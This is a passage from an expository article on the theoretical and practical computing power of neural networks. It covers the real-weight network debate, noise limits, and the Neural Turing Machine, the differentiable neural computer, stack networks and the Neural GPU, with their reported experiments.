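This is an AND of all three inputs, an OR of the first and third, a NOT of the second, and an OR of those three results. An 8 separates each circuit from the next. The code uses only even digits, which leaves gaps between the possible values of W, as in the stack code.

A 16-unit part of the network counts 8s until it reaches the circuit for the current input length, then copies the circuit to another part, which runs it on the input. The whole network has fewer than about a thousand units, and W is its only weight that is not a fraction. Apart from W, the network uses the same machinery as in the previous section.

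Siegelmann and Sontag also proved the reverse, that a circuit of about T³ gates can do whatever such a network does in T steps. An error in a weight grows by at most a constant factor at each step, so only the first digits of each weight can affect the first T steps, and the number of digits that matter is proportional to T. A circuit can have those digits built in. Despite their infinite precision, the networks therefore probably cannot solve NP-hard problems, which include many search and scheduling problems, in polynomial time. If they could, much of the standard hierarchy of complexity classes would collapse, which few complexity theorists expect.

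### Where the answers come from

*Computation Beyond the Turing Limit* (Siegelmann, 1995) moves from mathematics toward physics. It describes the Church–Turing thesis as the claim that no realizable device is more powerful than a Turing machine, and suggests that analog devices may need a separate thesis, with the real-weight network as the standard. That version of the thesis is a claim about physical devices. The 1936 thesis is about what a person can compute by following instructions with pencil and paper, and it is not at risk because nobody can write down W or follow instructions that contain it. To threaten the physical claim, a real device would have to obtain the right infinite string of digits and read as many of them as it needs, despite noise.

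Martin Davis, a logician who worked on computability from the 1950s, thought the argument failed regardless of physics. In *Precision and Turing-computability*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Davis (2002) called Siegelmann's work "quite misleading" and summed up the result as "Non-computable inputs produce non-computable outputs." José Félix Costa replied that the inputs are ordinary finite strings and that the interesting result is the exact match with P/poly, but he did not claim that anyone could build such a machine. Davis answered that the weights are effectively inputs.

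Davis has the stronger argument. As he pointed out in the first post, if the weights are computable real numbers, such as π or the square root of 2, the network decides only what a Turing machine can decide. The machine computes as many digits of each weight as the first T steps require, simulates those steps, and computes more digits if it needs to go further. The network's extra power therefore comes from the uncomputable information in W, not from irrational numbers or continuous values. Costa's reply is a fair defense of the theorem, which is correct and shows something new about what polynomial time allows, but it does not justify the phrase "beyond the Turing limit".

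Siegelmann's later results with José Balcázar and Ricard Gavaldà fit this reading. They found an infinite series of classes of problems between P (what a Turing machine can do in polynomial time without advice) and P/poly. A network's place in the series depends on how much information the digits of its weights contain.

The information can also enter somewhere other than a weight. In the 1995 paper, Siegelmann describes a particle that bounces among mirrors, with all the advice built into the shape of the first mirror. According to UMass Amherst's *Super-Turing Computation*, a page from Siegelmann's laboratory, networks with fractional weights have power between P and P/poly if they can toss a coin whose probability of heads is an arbitrary real number. Repeated tosses reveal the digits of that probability, but each further binary digit takes about four times as many tosses. Cabessa and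 Siegelmann (2014) studied networks whose weights, connections and number of neurons change over time, and found that they have the same power as networks with fixed real weights. They placed no constraint on how the changes happen, so the endless schedule of changes can supply the information that W supplied.

In each case the information has to come from somewhere. A designer would need to know which programs halt before writing down W for the halting problem. Training would not find W either, because gradient descent on a digital computer can only produce rational numbers, and a finite set of examples determines only finitely many digits.

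### Precision

Siegelmann answers that nobody has to write W down, because physical processes already depend on exact quantities. For example, the planets move according to the exact values of their masses and the gravitational constant, whether or not anyone can measure them. *Neural and Super-Turing Computing* calls the real-weight network a mathematical idealization, like continuous space.

Suppose that physical constants really do have infinitely many digits. Almost all real numbers are uncomputable, since there are far more of them than there are programs, so a constant picked at random would almost certainly be uncomputable too. It would also be useless. Its digits would be random, and they would not list which programs stop or describe any circuit worth running. For a physical constant to be an answer book, its digits would have to match the numbering of programs that some computer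 scientist happened to choose, and no physical theory gives a reason to expect that. The blog post *Real Numbers and Hypercomputation* (2006) is also skeptical of proposals of this kind. (Hypercomputation is Jack Copeland's word for computing what no Turing machine can.)

Siegelmann also argues that infinite precision is unnecessary, because a run of q steps needs only about q bits of each quantity. That is correct, but it weakens the case. The best-measured physical constants are known to about twelve decimal digits, or about twelve digits in base 9, while the example circuit above, with three inputs and four gates, needs 26 base-9 digits. If a run depends on only finitely many digits of W, a Turing machine with those digits in its rule table produces the same output. The network therefore differs from Turing machines only when all of its infinitely many possible runs are considered together.

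No finite set of measurements can show that a machine computes something uncomputable, because every finite list of numbers is also the beginning of a computable sequence. Davis's *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation* (2006) illustrates this with a hypothetical machine whose engineers guarantee that it will print an uncomputable sequence. Finite tests cannot prove that a laptop multiplies correctly for all inputs either, but people trust laptops because they understand how the circuits work. Trusting a hypercomputer in the same way would require a theory explaining why its hidden digits are the right ones, and nobody has such a theory. Researchers have built a prototype real-weight network out of optical parts and reported that it computes beyond what Turing-machine-based computers can do, but measurements alone cannot establish this.

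### Noise

Siegelmann and Sontag claimed only a mild robustness for their networks. For any running time T, some level of error is small enough not to affect the first T steps, but that level shrinks exponentially as T grows. In the circuit-reading part, each move to the next digit magnifies any error in the stored number, as a pop from the stack does, here by a factor of 9. An error of one in a million grows to 0.06 after five digits and 0.53 after six, which is wider than the gaps between the digits.

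In 1998, Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved that an analog network can recognize at most the regular languages, as a finite automaton does, if noise disturbs it at every step and does not shrink as the run gets longer. This holds for a broad class of noise, however small. Noise spreads each state over a range of possible next states. Two states that are much closer together than the width of this range have almost the same distribution of next states, and the network cannot reliably tell them apart afterward. The states lie in a bounded region, so the network can distinguish only finitely many of them in practice. W no longer matters, because the noise hides all but its first few digits.

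Sontag, who helped devise the real-weight network, published a stronger result with Maass in 1999. They showed that the network cannot recognize all regular languages if it has Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, or other common kinds of noise that can push its state far from the correct value. Such a noisy network can recognize only languages in which the last few symbols of a string decide whether it belongs, apart from finitely many strings.

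To see why, suppose the clouds from any two states always overlap by at least 1%. Each new symbol then removes at least 1% of the remaining difference made by earlier symbols, so after 110 symbols less than a third of it is left. A network that must accept correct strings at least two-thirds of the time, and incorrect ones at most one-third, needs a difference of at least a third. It therefore cannot determine whether a long string began with a 1, which a three-state automaton can do.

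How much this matters in practice depends on the size of the noise. Suppose a unit stores one bit as 0 or 1 and rounds it to the nearer value at every step. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 flips the bit about once in 3.5 million steps, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 flips it less than once in 10⁵⁰⁰ steps. The 1999 theorem still applies to such a unit because it covers strings of every length, but no actual string is long enough for anyone to notice. Digital computers survive electrical noise in the same way, by restoring each signal to one of two values. But rounding would also erase all but the first few digits of W, so a network can't use it to protect itself from noise and still keep its answer book. Turing gave much the same reason in 1936 for allowing only finitely many symbols.

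## The Neural Turing Machine of 2014

The networks in the last two sections store their memory in the digits of a few numbers. Rounding destroys that memory, and training is unlikely to teach a network to store it this way. The Neural Turing Machine (NTM) keeps its memory outside the network, in a grid of ordinary numbers that the network learns to read and write. Graves, Wayne and Danihelka of Google DeepMind described the design in *Neural Turing Machines* (2014) and trained it on five small tasks.

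### Why they added memory

Graves and colleagues accepted Siegelmann and Sontag's proof that recurrent networks are Turing-complete, but pointed out that this depends on the right wiring and that "what is possible in principle is not always what is simple in practice". An LSTM needs more units to store a longer list, and its number of weights grows with the square of the number of units, so doubling the units roughly quadruples the weights to learn. A computer program stays the same size when someone installs more memory. Likewise, adding memory locations to an NTM adds no weights, because its weights belong to the controller, the network that decides what to read and write.

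"Neural Turing Machines" also addresses two objections that Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn raised in 1988. They argued that neural networks could not assign a value to a role, as people do when they understand who is speaking to whom in "Mary spoke to John", and that networks with inputs of fixed length could not match people's ability to handle structures of varying length. A memory with separate locations helps with both problems, because any value can go in any location and a longer input takes up more locations.

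The controller can be an LSTM or a feedforward network. At each step it receives the next input and whatever it read from memory one step earlier, and it produces an output and instructions for its read and write heads. Graves and colleagues compare the controller to a computer's processor, the memory to its RAM, and an LSTM controller's hidden state to the processor's registers. A feedforward controller has no registers, but it can compensate by reading and writing the same memory location at every step. With only one read head, it reads one stored vector per step, so it cannot combine two of them in a single step.

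### Reading and writing

A Turing machine's head sits on one cell at a time. Gradient descent cannot train such a head directly, because it works by small changes and the head can only move by whole cells. In an NTM, each head reads or writes every memory location at once, some much more strongly than others. The memory M is a grid with N rows, called locations, each holding a list of numbers. A head's weighting w is a list of N non-negative numbers that sum to one, where w(i) is how strongly the head reads or writes location i.

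Reading returns the weighted sum of the rows:

r = w(1)M(1) + w(2)M(2) + … + w(N)M(N)

If w is 1 at location 5 and 0 elsewhere, r is row 5. If w is split evenly between locations 5 and 6, r is the average of the two rows, which is usually useless. But r changes smoothly with w, so gradient descent can calculate whether a little more weight on location 5 would have reduced the error.

Writing has two parts, erasing and then adding, an idea that Graves and colleagues took from the gates of the LSTM. The controller produces an erase vector e, with entries between 0 and 1, and an add vector a. Each row then changes as follows, entry by entry:

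erase: M(i) becomes M(i) × (1 − w(i)e)

add: M(i) becomes M(i) + w(i)a

Suppose one entry of row 5 holds 0.7 and should now hold 0.3, so e is 1 and a is 0.3 for that entry. With w(5) = 1, erasing leaves 0 and adding gives 0.3. With w(5) = 0.5, erasing leaves 0.35 and adding gives 0.5 instead of 0.3. An unfocused head therefore corrupts memory when it writes, as well as misreading it.

### Choosing the location

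At every step, each head computes a new weighting from its previous one and five further instructions from the controller.

It starts with a content match. The controller supplies a key vector k, and the head compares it with each row using the cosine similarity K, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. A softmax turns the similarities into a weighting c:

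c(i) = exp(β·K(k, M(i))) / Σⱼ exp(β·K(k, M(j)))

The key strength β determines how strongly the head favors the best match. Suppose that one of 128 rows matches the key perfectly and the other 127 have similarity 0. The matching row gets 2% of the weight if β is 1, 54% if β is 5 and 99.4% if β is 10. (Attention in transformers picks out earlier tokens in much the same way.)

An interpolation gate g, between 0 and 1, then mixes this weighting with the head's weighting from the step before:

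v(i) = g·c(i) + (1 − g)·w_before(i)

The head jumps to the match if g is 1 and continues from its previous position if g is 0.

The shift comes next. The controller gives three numbers that sum to one, for moving back one location, staying put and moving forward one location. Each location shares out its weight in these proportions:

u(i) = s(+1)·v(i−1) + s(0)·v(i) + s(−1)·v(i+1)

The memory is a ring, so the location after the last one is the first one.

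The three shift numbers come from a softmax, which never outputs an exact 0 or 1, so every shift blurs the head's focus a little. The final step, sharpening, raises each weight to a power γ of at least 1 and rescales the results so that they sum to one again:

w(i) = u(i)^γ / Σⱼ u(j)^γ

Graves and colleagues give the example of shift weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Here is how these weights, followed by sharpening with an exponent of 3, affect a head focused entirely on location 5.

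| | Location 4 | Location 5 | Location 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After the shift | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Cubed | 0.001 | 0.512 | 0.001 |
| Divided by their sum, 0.514 | 0.002 | 0.996 | 0.002 |

Without sharpening, the blur accumulates. The strongest location would have only about 0.2 of the weight after 20 such shifts, and about 0.08 after 120. With sharpening at every step, it stays at about 0.996 indefinitely. The recurrent network with its stack codes had no correction of this kind, and each pop multiplied any error by 4.

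Sharpening cannot help if the controller's shift is ambiguous, because it adds weight to whichever location already has the most. If a shift gives 0.5 to staying and 0.5 to moving on, the two locations keep equal weight whatever the exponent. If the wrong location has slightly more weight, sharpening increases the error.

The controller can set g and s to look up a row by content, to look up a row and then move to a neighbor, or to walk along the memory without looking anything up. Some forms of generalization in the experiments needed the shifts, although content matching could in principle do all three alone, since a row can include its own address.

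### Copying a list

Graves and colleagues compared three networks: an NTM with a feedforward controller, an NTM with an LSTM controller, and a three-layer LSTM with no external memory. Every NTM had 128 memory locations, each holding 20 numbers. The networks differed greatly in size.

| Task | Weights, NTM with feedforward controller | Weights, NTM with LSTM controller | Weights, LSTM alone |
|---|---|---|---|
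| Copy | 17,162 | 67,561 | 1,352,969 |
| Repeat copy | 16,712 | 66,111 | 5,312,007 |
| Associative recall | 146,845 | 70,330 | 1,344,518 |
| Dynamic n-grams | 14,656 | 61,749 | 331,905 |
| Priority sort | 508,305 | 269,038 | 384,424 |

In the copy task, the network receives a list of random eight-bit vectors, then an end marker, and must output the list with no further input. The training lists had between 1 and 20 vectors. There are 2¹⁶⁰ possible lists of 20 vectors, so a network cannot succeed by memorizing them. Both NTMs learned much faster than the LSTM and reached a lower error.

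The more interesting test used longer lists than any in training. The NTM copied lists of 30 and 50 vectors with very few mistakes. The LSTM was almost perfect up to 20 vectors but failed on longer lists, and the longer the list, the fewer vectors it got right before going wrong. At 120 vectors the NTM made a few small errors and one large one, when it output a vector twice and so put every later vector one place late. This counts as a very bad copy, although it would look nearly perfect to a person.

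To find out how the NTM was copying, the researchers plotted where its heads were at each step. The read head visited exactly the locations that the write head had used, in the same order, with a sharp focus on one location at a time. They summarized the procedure in pseudocode, which amounts to this:

1. Move the head to the start location.
2. Until the end marker arrives, take each vector, write it at the head and move the head on by one.
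3. Return the head to the start location.
4. Repeatedly read the vector at the head, output it and move the head on by one.

The network jumps back to the start by content matching and makes its other moves by shifts. Gradient descent used examples to find the loop and the store that the approximation theorems in the first section could not provide. But the researchers inferred the pseudocode from their plots, and the network only approximates it, since the procedure as written would never output a vector twice.

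One would expect the duplicated vector if the head failed to move forward once. Small errors in the stored numbers don't build up, because each vector is written once and read once, and rounding the output to 0 or 1 removes most of them. But the head's position depends on every earlier step. Copying 120 vectors takes over 240 steps, and a single missed move spoils everything after it.

Memory size sets a hard limit as well. After 128 locations the shifts wrapped around the ring, and new vectors overwrote the oldest ones.

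### Four more tasks

**Repeat copy** adds a number to the end of the list, and the network must output the list that many times and then an end marker. The networks trained on lists of 1 to 10 vectors with 1 to 10 repeats. Both the NTM and the LSTM solved the task perfectly within this range, although the LSTM had over 300 times as many weights as the smaller NTM. On lists twice as long, the NTM was nearly perfect and the LSTM failed. With twice as many repeats, the NTM still copied the list fairly accurately but could not keep count, and it output the end marker after every copy from the twelfth onward.

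Graves and colleagues attributed this to how they supplied the number of repeats, as a single value scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. If the numbers from 1 to 10 are equally likely, 10 becomes about 1.6 and 20 becomes about 5.0, far outside the training range. A Turing machine would keep the count in symbols on its tape and cross one off after each copy. The NTM could have done the same in its memory, but training didn't require it, because the network only had to tell ten values apart.

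**Associative recall** tests whether the network can follow a pointer. The network receives a list of items, each made of three six-bit vectors, then one of those items as a query, and must output the item that came next in the list. Training lists had 2 to 6 items. The NTM reached near-zero error after about 30,000 training episodes, and the LSTM had not done so after a million. The NTM with the feedforward controller was nearly perfect on lists of 12 items, and on lists of 15 its average error was below one bit per sequence.

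The plots showed that the controller had learned an efficient method. Whenever an item ended, it wrote a compressed code for the item in the next memory location. When the query arrived, it computed the query's code, found the matching location by content and shifted the head forward by one, to the start of the following item. The resulting data structure combines addressing by content with addressing by location.

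**Dynamic n-grams** is a prediction task. A random table gives the probability that the next bit is 1 after each of the 32 possible patterns of five bits. The network sees 200 bits generated from a table that is new for every sequence, and must predict each bit as it goes. The best possible predictor counts how often 1 and 0 have followed the current pattern, N₁ and N₀ times, and predicts a 1 with probability

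(N₁ + ½) / (N₁ + N₀ + 1)

If the pattern has appeared three times before, followed twice by 1 and once by 0, the optimal probability of a 1 coming next is 2.5/4 = 0.625. The NTM came close to optimal predictions but never quite reached them, and it did slightly but significantly better than the LSTM. Its heads returned to the same location each time the same pattern came up, and what it wrote there looked like a running count. It made one of its clear mistakes when it went to the location for 01111 instead of the one for 01101.

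In the **priority sort** task, the network receives 20 random vectors, each with a priority between −1 and 1, and must output the 16 with the highest priority, in order of priority. Both NTMs did substantially better than the LSTM. The NTM with a feedforward controller needed eight read heads and eight write heads for its best performance, probably because it had to compare several stored vectors at once and had no hidden state to hold them in.

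The researchers had chosen 16 to see whether the network would discover a binary heap, a tree-shaped structure that programmers use for sorting. It found a simpler method, writing each vector at a location roughly proportional to its priority and then reading the locations in order. Even if the network spread the priorities evenly over all 128 locations, 20 random ones would all get different locations only about a fifth of the time, so the network must either handle near ties some other way or make mistakes on them.

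### Training it again

Graves and colleagues called their experiments preliminary and did not publish their code. Other researchers found the results hard to reproduce. *Structured Memory for Neural Turing Machines* (2015) reports that not every training run converged on the copy and recall tasks. Collier and Beel (2018), in *Implementing Neural Turing Machines*, examined seven open-source versions. In three of them, the gradients sometimes became NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation such as 0/0), which ruins a training run. Others learned slowly or came with no report of how fast they learned.

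Faria and Candido Junior (2026) explain in *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines* that the sharpening formula is one cause of the NaNs. Suppose a head early in training has its weight spread evenly over 128 locations, so that each has 1/128, and the controller chooses an exponent of 22. Each power is then 2⁻¹⁵⁴, which is too small for a 32-bit number and rounds to 0. The sum is also 0, so the formula divides 0 by 0, although the correct answer is 1/128 for every location. Faria and Candido Junior avoid the problem by working with logarithms and converting back only at the end. Earlier versions had limited the controller's outputs to an arbitrary range.

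Collier and Beel found that the initial contents of the memory also mattered a great deal. The original paper says only that they are "bias values", and five of the seven versions filled the memory with random numbers. Collier and Beel compared this with setting every number to 0.000001 and with learning the initial contents by gradient descent, running each option ten times per task. The constant was the fastest in every case:

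| Task | Learned contents | Random contents |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | 3.5 times slower | not solved in the time allowed |
| Repeat copy | 1.43 times slower | 1.35 times slower |
| Associative recall | 1.15 times slower | 5.3 times slower |

With the constant, their NTM learned the copy task four to five times faster than an LSTM and solved associative recall, which the LSTM again failed to solve. It learned only slightly more slowly than the differentiable neural computer, DeepMind's successor to the NTM. These results confirm the original learning speeds on three of the five tasks. Collier and Beel did not test the claim about longer inputs, because their test sequences were the same lengths as those used in training.

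Aleš (2016), in a short report also titled *Neural Turing Machines*, retrained the original design with a feedforward controller to copy lists of up to 20 vectors, then tested it on 10,000 lists at each of several lengths. It made no errors at length 30. At length 120, only 36 of the 10,000 lists had an error, always a single wrong bit, so the duplicated vector of 2014 was a fault of one trained network and not of the design. Results on repeat copy were less consistent. With 20 vectors and 20 repeats, 104 of 10,000 outputs had an error, but with 10 vectors and 20 repeats, 4,418 did. Oddly, the shorter lists were much harder, and Aleš does not explain why.

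Le, Tran and Venkatesh (2019) reran all five tasks in *Neural Stored-program Memory* and added a longer version of the copy task, for which they doubled the memory to 256 locations. For each task, they trained five networks and measured the best one's average error, in bits per sequence, on 1,000 harder examples.

| Task | Trained on | Tested on | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1–20 vectors | 120 vectors | 0.00 |
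| Long copy | 1–40 vectors | 200 vectors | 16.04 |
| Repeat copy | 1–10 vectors, 1–10 repeats | 10–20 vectors, 10–20 repeats | 405.10 |
| Associative recall | 2–6 items | 6–20 items | 7.66 |
| Dynamic n-grams | 50 bits | 200 bits | 132.59 |
| Priority sort | best 16 of 20 | all 20 of 20 | 24.41 |

Because the bits are random, the network could not have brought the n-gram figure near zero. The other figures show that the NTM copies far more reliably than it performs its other tasks, and that even the best of five runs can fail on a list five times longer than any in training.

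The most recent results are better, though they vary between training runs. Faria and Candido Junior trained their corrected NTM on six tasks, including reversing a string, adding binary numbers and doing arithmetic modulo 5. The networks wrote out intermediate steps where a task had any. Training inputs had up to 40 symbols and test inputs had 41 to 120, with a larger memory for the test. On every task, at least one of ten NTM runs got every test input exactly right, whereas the best LSTM on any task got 14% exactly right. But only 35% of NTM runs were perfect. The average accuracy was 97%, so most of the other runs had learned nearly the right procedure but still made occasional errors.

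Part of the difficulty is the depth of the computation. Gradient descent has to trace each error back through every step of a sequence, and each step includes reads, writes and all the stages of addressing. Copying ten vectors ten times takes more than 110 steps. Aleš names this depth as the reason NTMs are hard to train. It also helps explain why small choices, such as the starting contents of the memory, make such a large difference.

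### Whether the name fits

Graves and colleagues named the Neural Turing Machine by analogy with the tape that Turing added to a finite-state machine. They did not prove any theorem about what it can compute, but Zaremba and Sutskever called it "computationally universal" in *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines* (2015).

The NTM as built is not Turing-complete. Its memory holds 128 × 20 = 2,560 numbers, which at 32 bits each come to 81,920 bits, or about 10 kilobytes. The controller and the weightings add a fixed number of bits, so the whole system is a finite automaton, though one with an enormous number of states. Chung and Siegelmann, as well as Mali and colleagues, give the same reason and say that the NTM can only simulate Turing machines whose tape has a fixed length.

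The usual defense of calling a laptop Turing-complete, that the same design would work with more memory, has some force for the NTM too, since its weights do not depend on the number of locations. Faria and Candido Junior relied on this when they enlarged the memory for testing. (It fails for some versions. Collier and Beel learned a starting weighting for each head, with one number per location, so their trained heads fit only one size of memory.)

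The defense does not extend to unlimited memory. In the earlier example, a perfect match among 128 rows received 99.4% of the weight with a key strength of 10. Among a million rows, the same match would receive about 2%, and most of what the head read would come from other rows. The controller would have to raise β as the memory grew, and training on 128 locations does not teach it to do that.

The length of the sequence also limits the NTM's running time, because the NTM takes one step for each item of input or output. Zaremba and Sutskever point out that a model is Turing-complete if it has both unlimited memory and control over when it produces output, but the NTM of 2014 has neither.

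Le and colleagues make a different criticism. Turing's universal machine reads its program from the tape, but an NTM's memory holds only data, and its program is in the controller's weights, which stop changing when training ends. Graves and colleagues therefore trained a separate network for each task. Some setting of the weights might make the controller behave like a universal machine (with a fixed length of tape), but nobody has shown that training would find it, and the evidence suggests it wouldn't. When Le and colleagues gave a single NTM a copy task followed by associative recall, it failed, although it could learn either one separately. The network tended to keep using its memory in one way. For example, after learning copy and repeat copy together, it read its memory as if for repeat copy throughout.

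Each trained NTM is closer to a single rule table with a short tape than to a computer. Not all of its parts were new. Das, Giles and Sun had attached an external stack to a recurrent network in 1992, and in 1996 Kilian and Siegelmann described a Turing-complete network that was differentiable throughout. The NTM added a memory with addresses that a network could learn to use by gradient descent, given only examples of inputs and correct outputs. It learned to store a list in consecutive locations and to mark the end of each item with a code, without being told to do either.

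Learning in this way takes a lot of computation, because every head touches every location at every step. The computation for each read or write therefore grows in proportion to the size of the memory, whereas a Turing machine's head touches one cell however long the tape is. Zaremba and Sutskever built a version whose heads move in whole steps, which avoids this growth and makes the model Turing-complete in principle. Gradient descent cannot train such moves, so they used reinforcement learning, which tries out moves and reinforces those that lead to good results. They found the model very difficult to train, and it solved only relatively simple problems. *HyperENTM* (2017) describes another version, by Greve, Jacobsen and Risi, which uses simulated evolution to find its networks and so does not need smooth heads either. It generalized perfectly to longer sequences on a copy task, and its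 tape can grow without limit.

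## The differentiable neural computer and later networks with trainable memory

A Neural Turing Machine (NTM) can look up a memory row by its content or shift to a neighboring row, but it doesn't record which rows are free or the order in which it wrote to them. DeepMind's differentiable neural computer (DNC), introduced in *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (Graves, Wayne and colleagues, 2016), keeps most of the NTM's design but replaces the shifts with two mechanisms that record this information.

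### Free rows and the order of writing

An NTM that stores two lists may write the second over part of the first, and it has no way to release a row that it no longer needs. The DNC gives each row a usage between 0 and 1. Writing to a row raises its usage, and after reading a row the controller can open a "free gate" that lowers it again. To find a place to write, the DNC sorts the rows from least to most used and gives each one this weight:

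a(row) = (1 − its usage) × (the product of the usages of all less-used rows)

Suppose three rows have usages of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. They get weights of 0.9, 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and 0, so nearly all of the write goes to the emptiest row. If every usage is 1, every weight is 0, and the controller must free a row before it can allocate one. Graves and colleagues tested this on a DNC with ten rows, which had to copy ten sequences one after another, 50 vectors in all. The network freed each row as it read it and reused the rows for the next sequence.

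An NTM can also lose the order of a list, because it recovers the order by stepping through consecutive rows. If the write head jumps elsewhere partway through, the read head has no record of where the list continues. The DNC keeps a table L in which L(i, j) is close to 1 if the network wrote to row i straight after row j. If it writes to rows 7, 2 and 9 in that order, L(2, 7) and L(9, 2) are both close to 1. Multiplying L by a weighting focused on row 7 gives a weighting focused on row 2, and multiplying L by that gives one focused on row 9. Swapping the table's rows and columns makes the head go backwards. Each read head blends forward steps, backward steps and content matching.

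The link matrix L has N² entries for a memory of N rows, which is about 262,000 for 512 rows and a trillion for a million rows. Graves and colleagues found no discernible loss in performance when they kept only about eight entries per row.

The allocation method works for any number of rows, so a DNC trained with 256 rows could use a memory of a different size without retraining. In principle, a program could add rows whenever the memory filled up. But content matching still uses a softmax over all the rows, so in a very large memory the matching row would get less of the weight, as in the NTM.

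### Stories, maps and blocks

The bAbI dataset contains 20 types of machine-generated question about very short stories. For example, given that sheep are afraid of wolves and Gertrude is a sheep, the network must answer what Gertrude is afraid of. One DNC trained on all 20 types had an average error of 3.8% and failed two types, meaning its error on them was above 5%. The best earlier system trained in the same way had an average error of 7.5% and failed six. The DNC's figure comes from the best of 20 training runs, which the researchers picked using separate validation questions.

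In the next tests, the network read a graph as a list of connections in random order, each with a start, an end and a label. Graves and colleagues trained it on random graphs, then tested it without retraining on the central London Underground and on an invented family tree.

| Test | Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Underground, traversal | Follow seven named lines from a station and report every stop | 98.8% |
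| Underground, shortest path | Find a shortest route of four steps between two stations | 55.3% |
| Family tree | Find a relative four steps away, such as a maternal great uncle | 81.8% |

The best LSTM reached only 37% accuracy on the first and easiest lesson of the traversal training, after almost two million examples. The DNC used its memory on this task in a way that was easy to interpret. It wrote each connection to its own row. While answering, one read head followed the links forwards through the list of instructions. The other used the current station and line as a key to find the matching row, which contained the missing destination.

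The shortest-path result is much weaker, even though the researchers gave the network ten extra steps to plan and restricted it to connections that left its current station. Breadth-first search, which takes a few lines of ordinary code, finds every shortest path.

The last test was a block puzzle on a 3 × 3 board with up to six numbered blocks. The network received up to ten goals, each a set of conditions such as "block 6 below block 2", and then a signal indicating which goal to carry out. The researchers trained 20 DNCs and 20 LSTMs by reinforcement learning, and only DNCs completed all the lessons. A simple classifier could predict the DNC's first move from its memory at the time it stored the goal, many steps before it moved. The classifier was 89% accurate, compared with 17% for guessing from how often each move occurred. The network had evidently computed part of its plan in advance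 and stored it.

Every experiment except bAbI needed a curriculum, a series of lessons that get gradually harder. All the experiments were small, with at most 512 rows of memory, and Graves and colleagues wrote that real-world data would require thousands or millions of rows.

### Stacks that a network learns to use

Joulin and Mikolov (2015), in *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets*, used a much simpler memory. Their recurrent network has several stacks and learns when to push and pop. It stores each symbol as a separate number, so a deep stack doesn't need the high precision required by Siegelmann and Sontag's network, which packed a whole stack into the digits of one number.

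Just as an NTM's head blends several rows, this network blends a push with a pop. If s(0) is the top of the stack, then

new s(0) = push × (new value) + pop × s(1)

new s(i) = push × s(i−1) + pop × s(i+1)

where push and pop sum to one. With push = 1, every value moves down a place. With push = 0.9, every cell becomes a blend of two neighbors, and these small errors build up over long sequences. Joulin and Mikolov partly solved this by rounding the choice to a clean push or pop at test time.

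They trained the networks on counting patterns with n below 20 and tested them with n up to 60. The table shows the share of lengths that each network got right. A network that handles only its training lengths scores at most about 33%.

| Pattern | Plain recurrent network | LSTM | Stacks | Stacks with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n a's, n b's | 25% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| n a's, n b's, n c's | 23.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
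| n a's, n b's, n c's, n d's | 13.3% | 68.3% | 100% | 100% |
| n a's, 2n b's | 23.3% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| n a's, m b's, n + m c's | 33.3% | 100% | 43.3% | 100% |

For the pattern with 2n b's, one trained network used two stacks, which both grew with each a. At the first b, one stack began to shrink while the other kept growing. When the shrinking stack was empty, the other began to shrink. This let the network count two runs of n b's.

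The stack networks also learned to add binary numbers. They trained on pairs with fewer than 20 digits in total and were tested on pairs with up to 60. One successful network kept the two numbers on separate stacks and the carry on a third. Some runs did not generalize. Gradient descent alone often failed on the harder patterns, so Joulin and Mikolov had to train from many random starting points.

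### The Neural GPU

A stack network takes one step per symbol, which is too few for schoolbook multiplication, where every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other. Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, designed a network that does more computation per symbol on longer inputs. They wanted to avoid the NTM's long chain of sequential steps and its need to access the whole memory at every step.

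The Neural GPU writes the whole input into a grid with one column per symbol. Instead of using heads to access memory, it updates every cell at once from its immediate neighbors, with the same small set of weights everywhere. For an input of n symbols it repeats the update n times, so it performs on the order of n² operations. The design closely resembles a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all follow one local rule. Computer scientists already knew that a cellular automaton can multiply two n-bit numbers in a number of steps proportional to n.

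Kaiser and Sutskever call the design Turing-complete in principle, but as built it always stops after n steps on a grid of n columns, so it cannot run programs that need more time or space than that.

The Neural GPU, trained on binary numbers of up to 20 bits, added and multiplied numbers of up to 2,000 bits without error in testing. The best of 729 runs of a stack network added 100-bit numbers correctly 88% of the time but never added 200-bit numbers correctly. An LSTM with attention fell to 73% accuracy on 25-bit addition and could not learn to multiply even 20-bit numbers.

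The Neural GPU's results came from the best of 729 runs, and usually only a few worked on 2,000-bit inputs. Training it to multiply required a curriculum, a little random noise, and six sets of weights that the training procedure slowly merged into one. Kaiser and Sutskever could not get it to learn decimal multiplication.

Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, trained networks to multiply decimal numbers by making them larger and using a better curriculum, which taught multiplication in base 2, then base 4, then base 10. The networks had still not quite learned arithmetic. One got more than 99% of random 100-digit multiplications right and could multiply 2 by 2, but it failed when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. Another failed on 38 of the 100 pairs of single digits when they were padded with zeros in the same way.

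Most of the trained networks failed at addition when a carry ran for more than about 20 places. A carry can run through every digit, as in 99999999 + 1, but random tests almost never include long carries. In random binary numbers, a carry passes through a given place only if the two bits there differ, which happens half the time. The chance that it continues for k places is 2⁻ᵏ, or about one in a million for 20 places. Adding long carries to the training data didn't help much, because 20-digit examples can only contain carries of up to 20 digits. The networks learned to handle those but usually failed at 30.

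Price and colleagues trained a decimal addition network from 1,121 random starting points and measured how long a carry each could handle before it was wrong more than half the time. The limit was between 7 and 9 digits for 94% of the networks and at least 33 for 5.5%, and the best reached 112. A rough extrapolation suggested that finding a network that could carry for 1,000 digits would take 200 million attempts. Averaging the outputs of several networks fixed the failures with zeros, because each network failed on different cases, but it didn't fix long carries, because all the networks failed on those.

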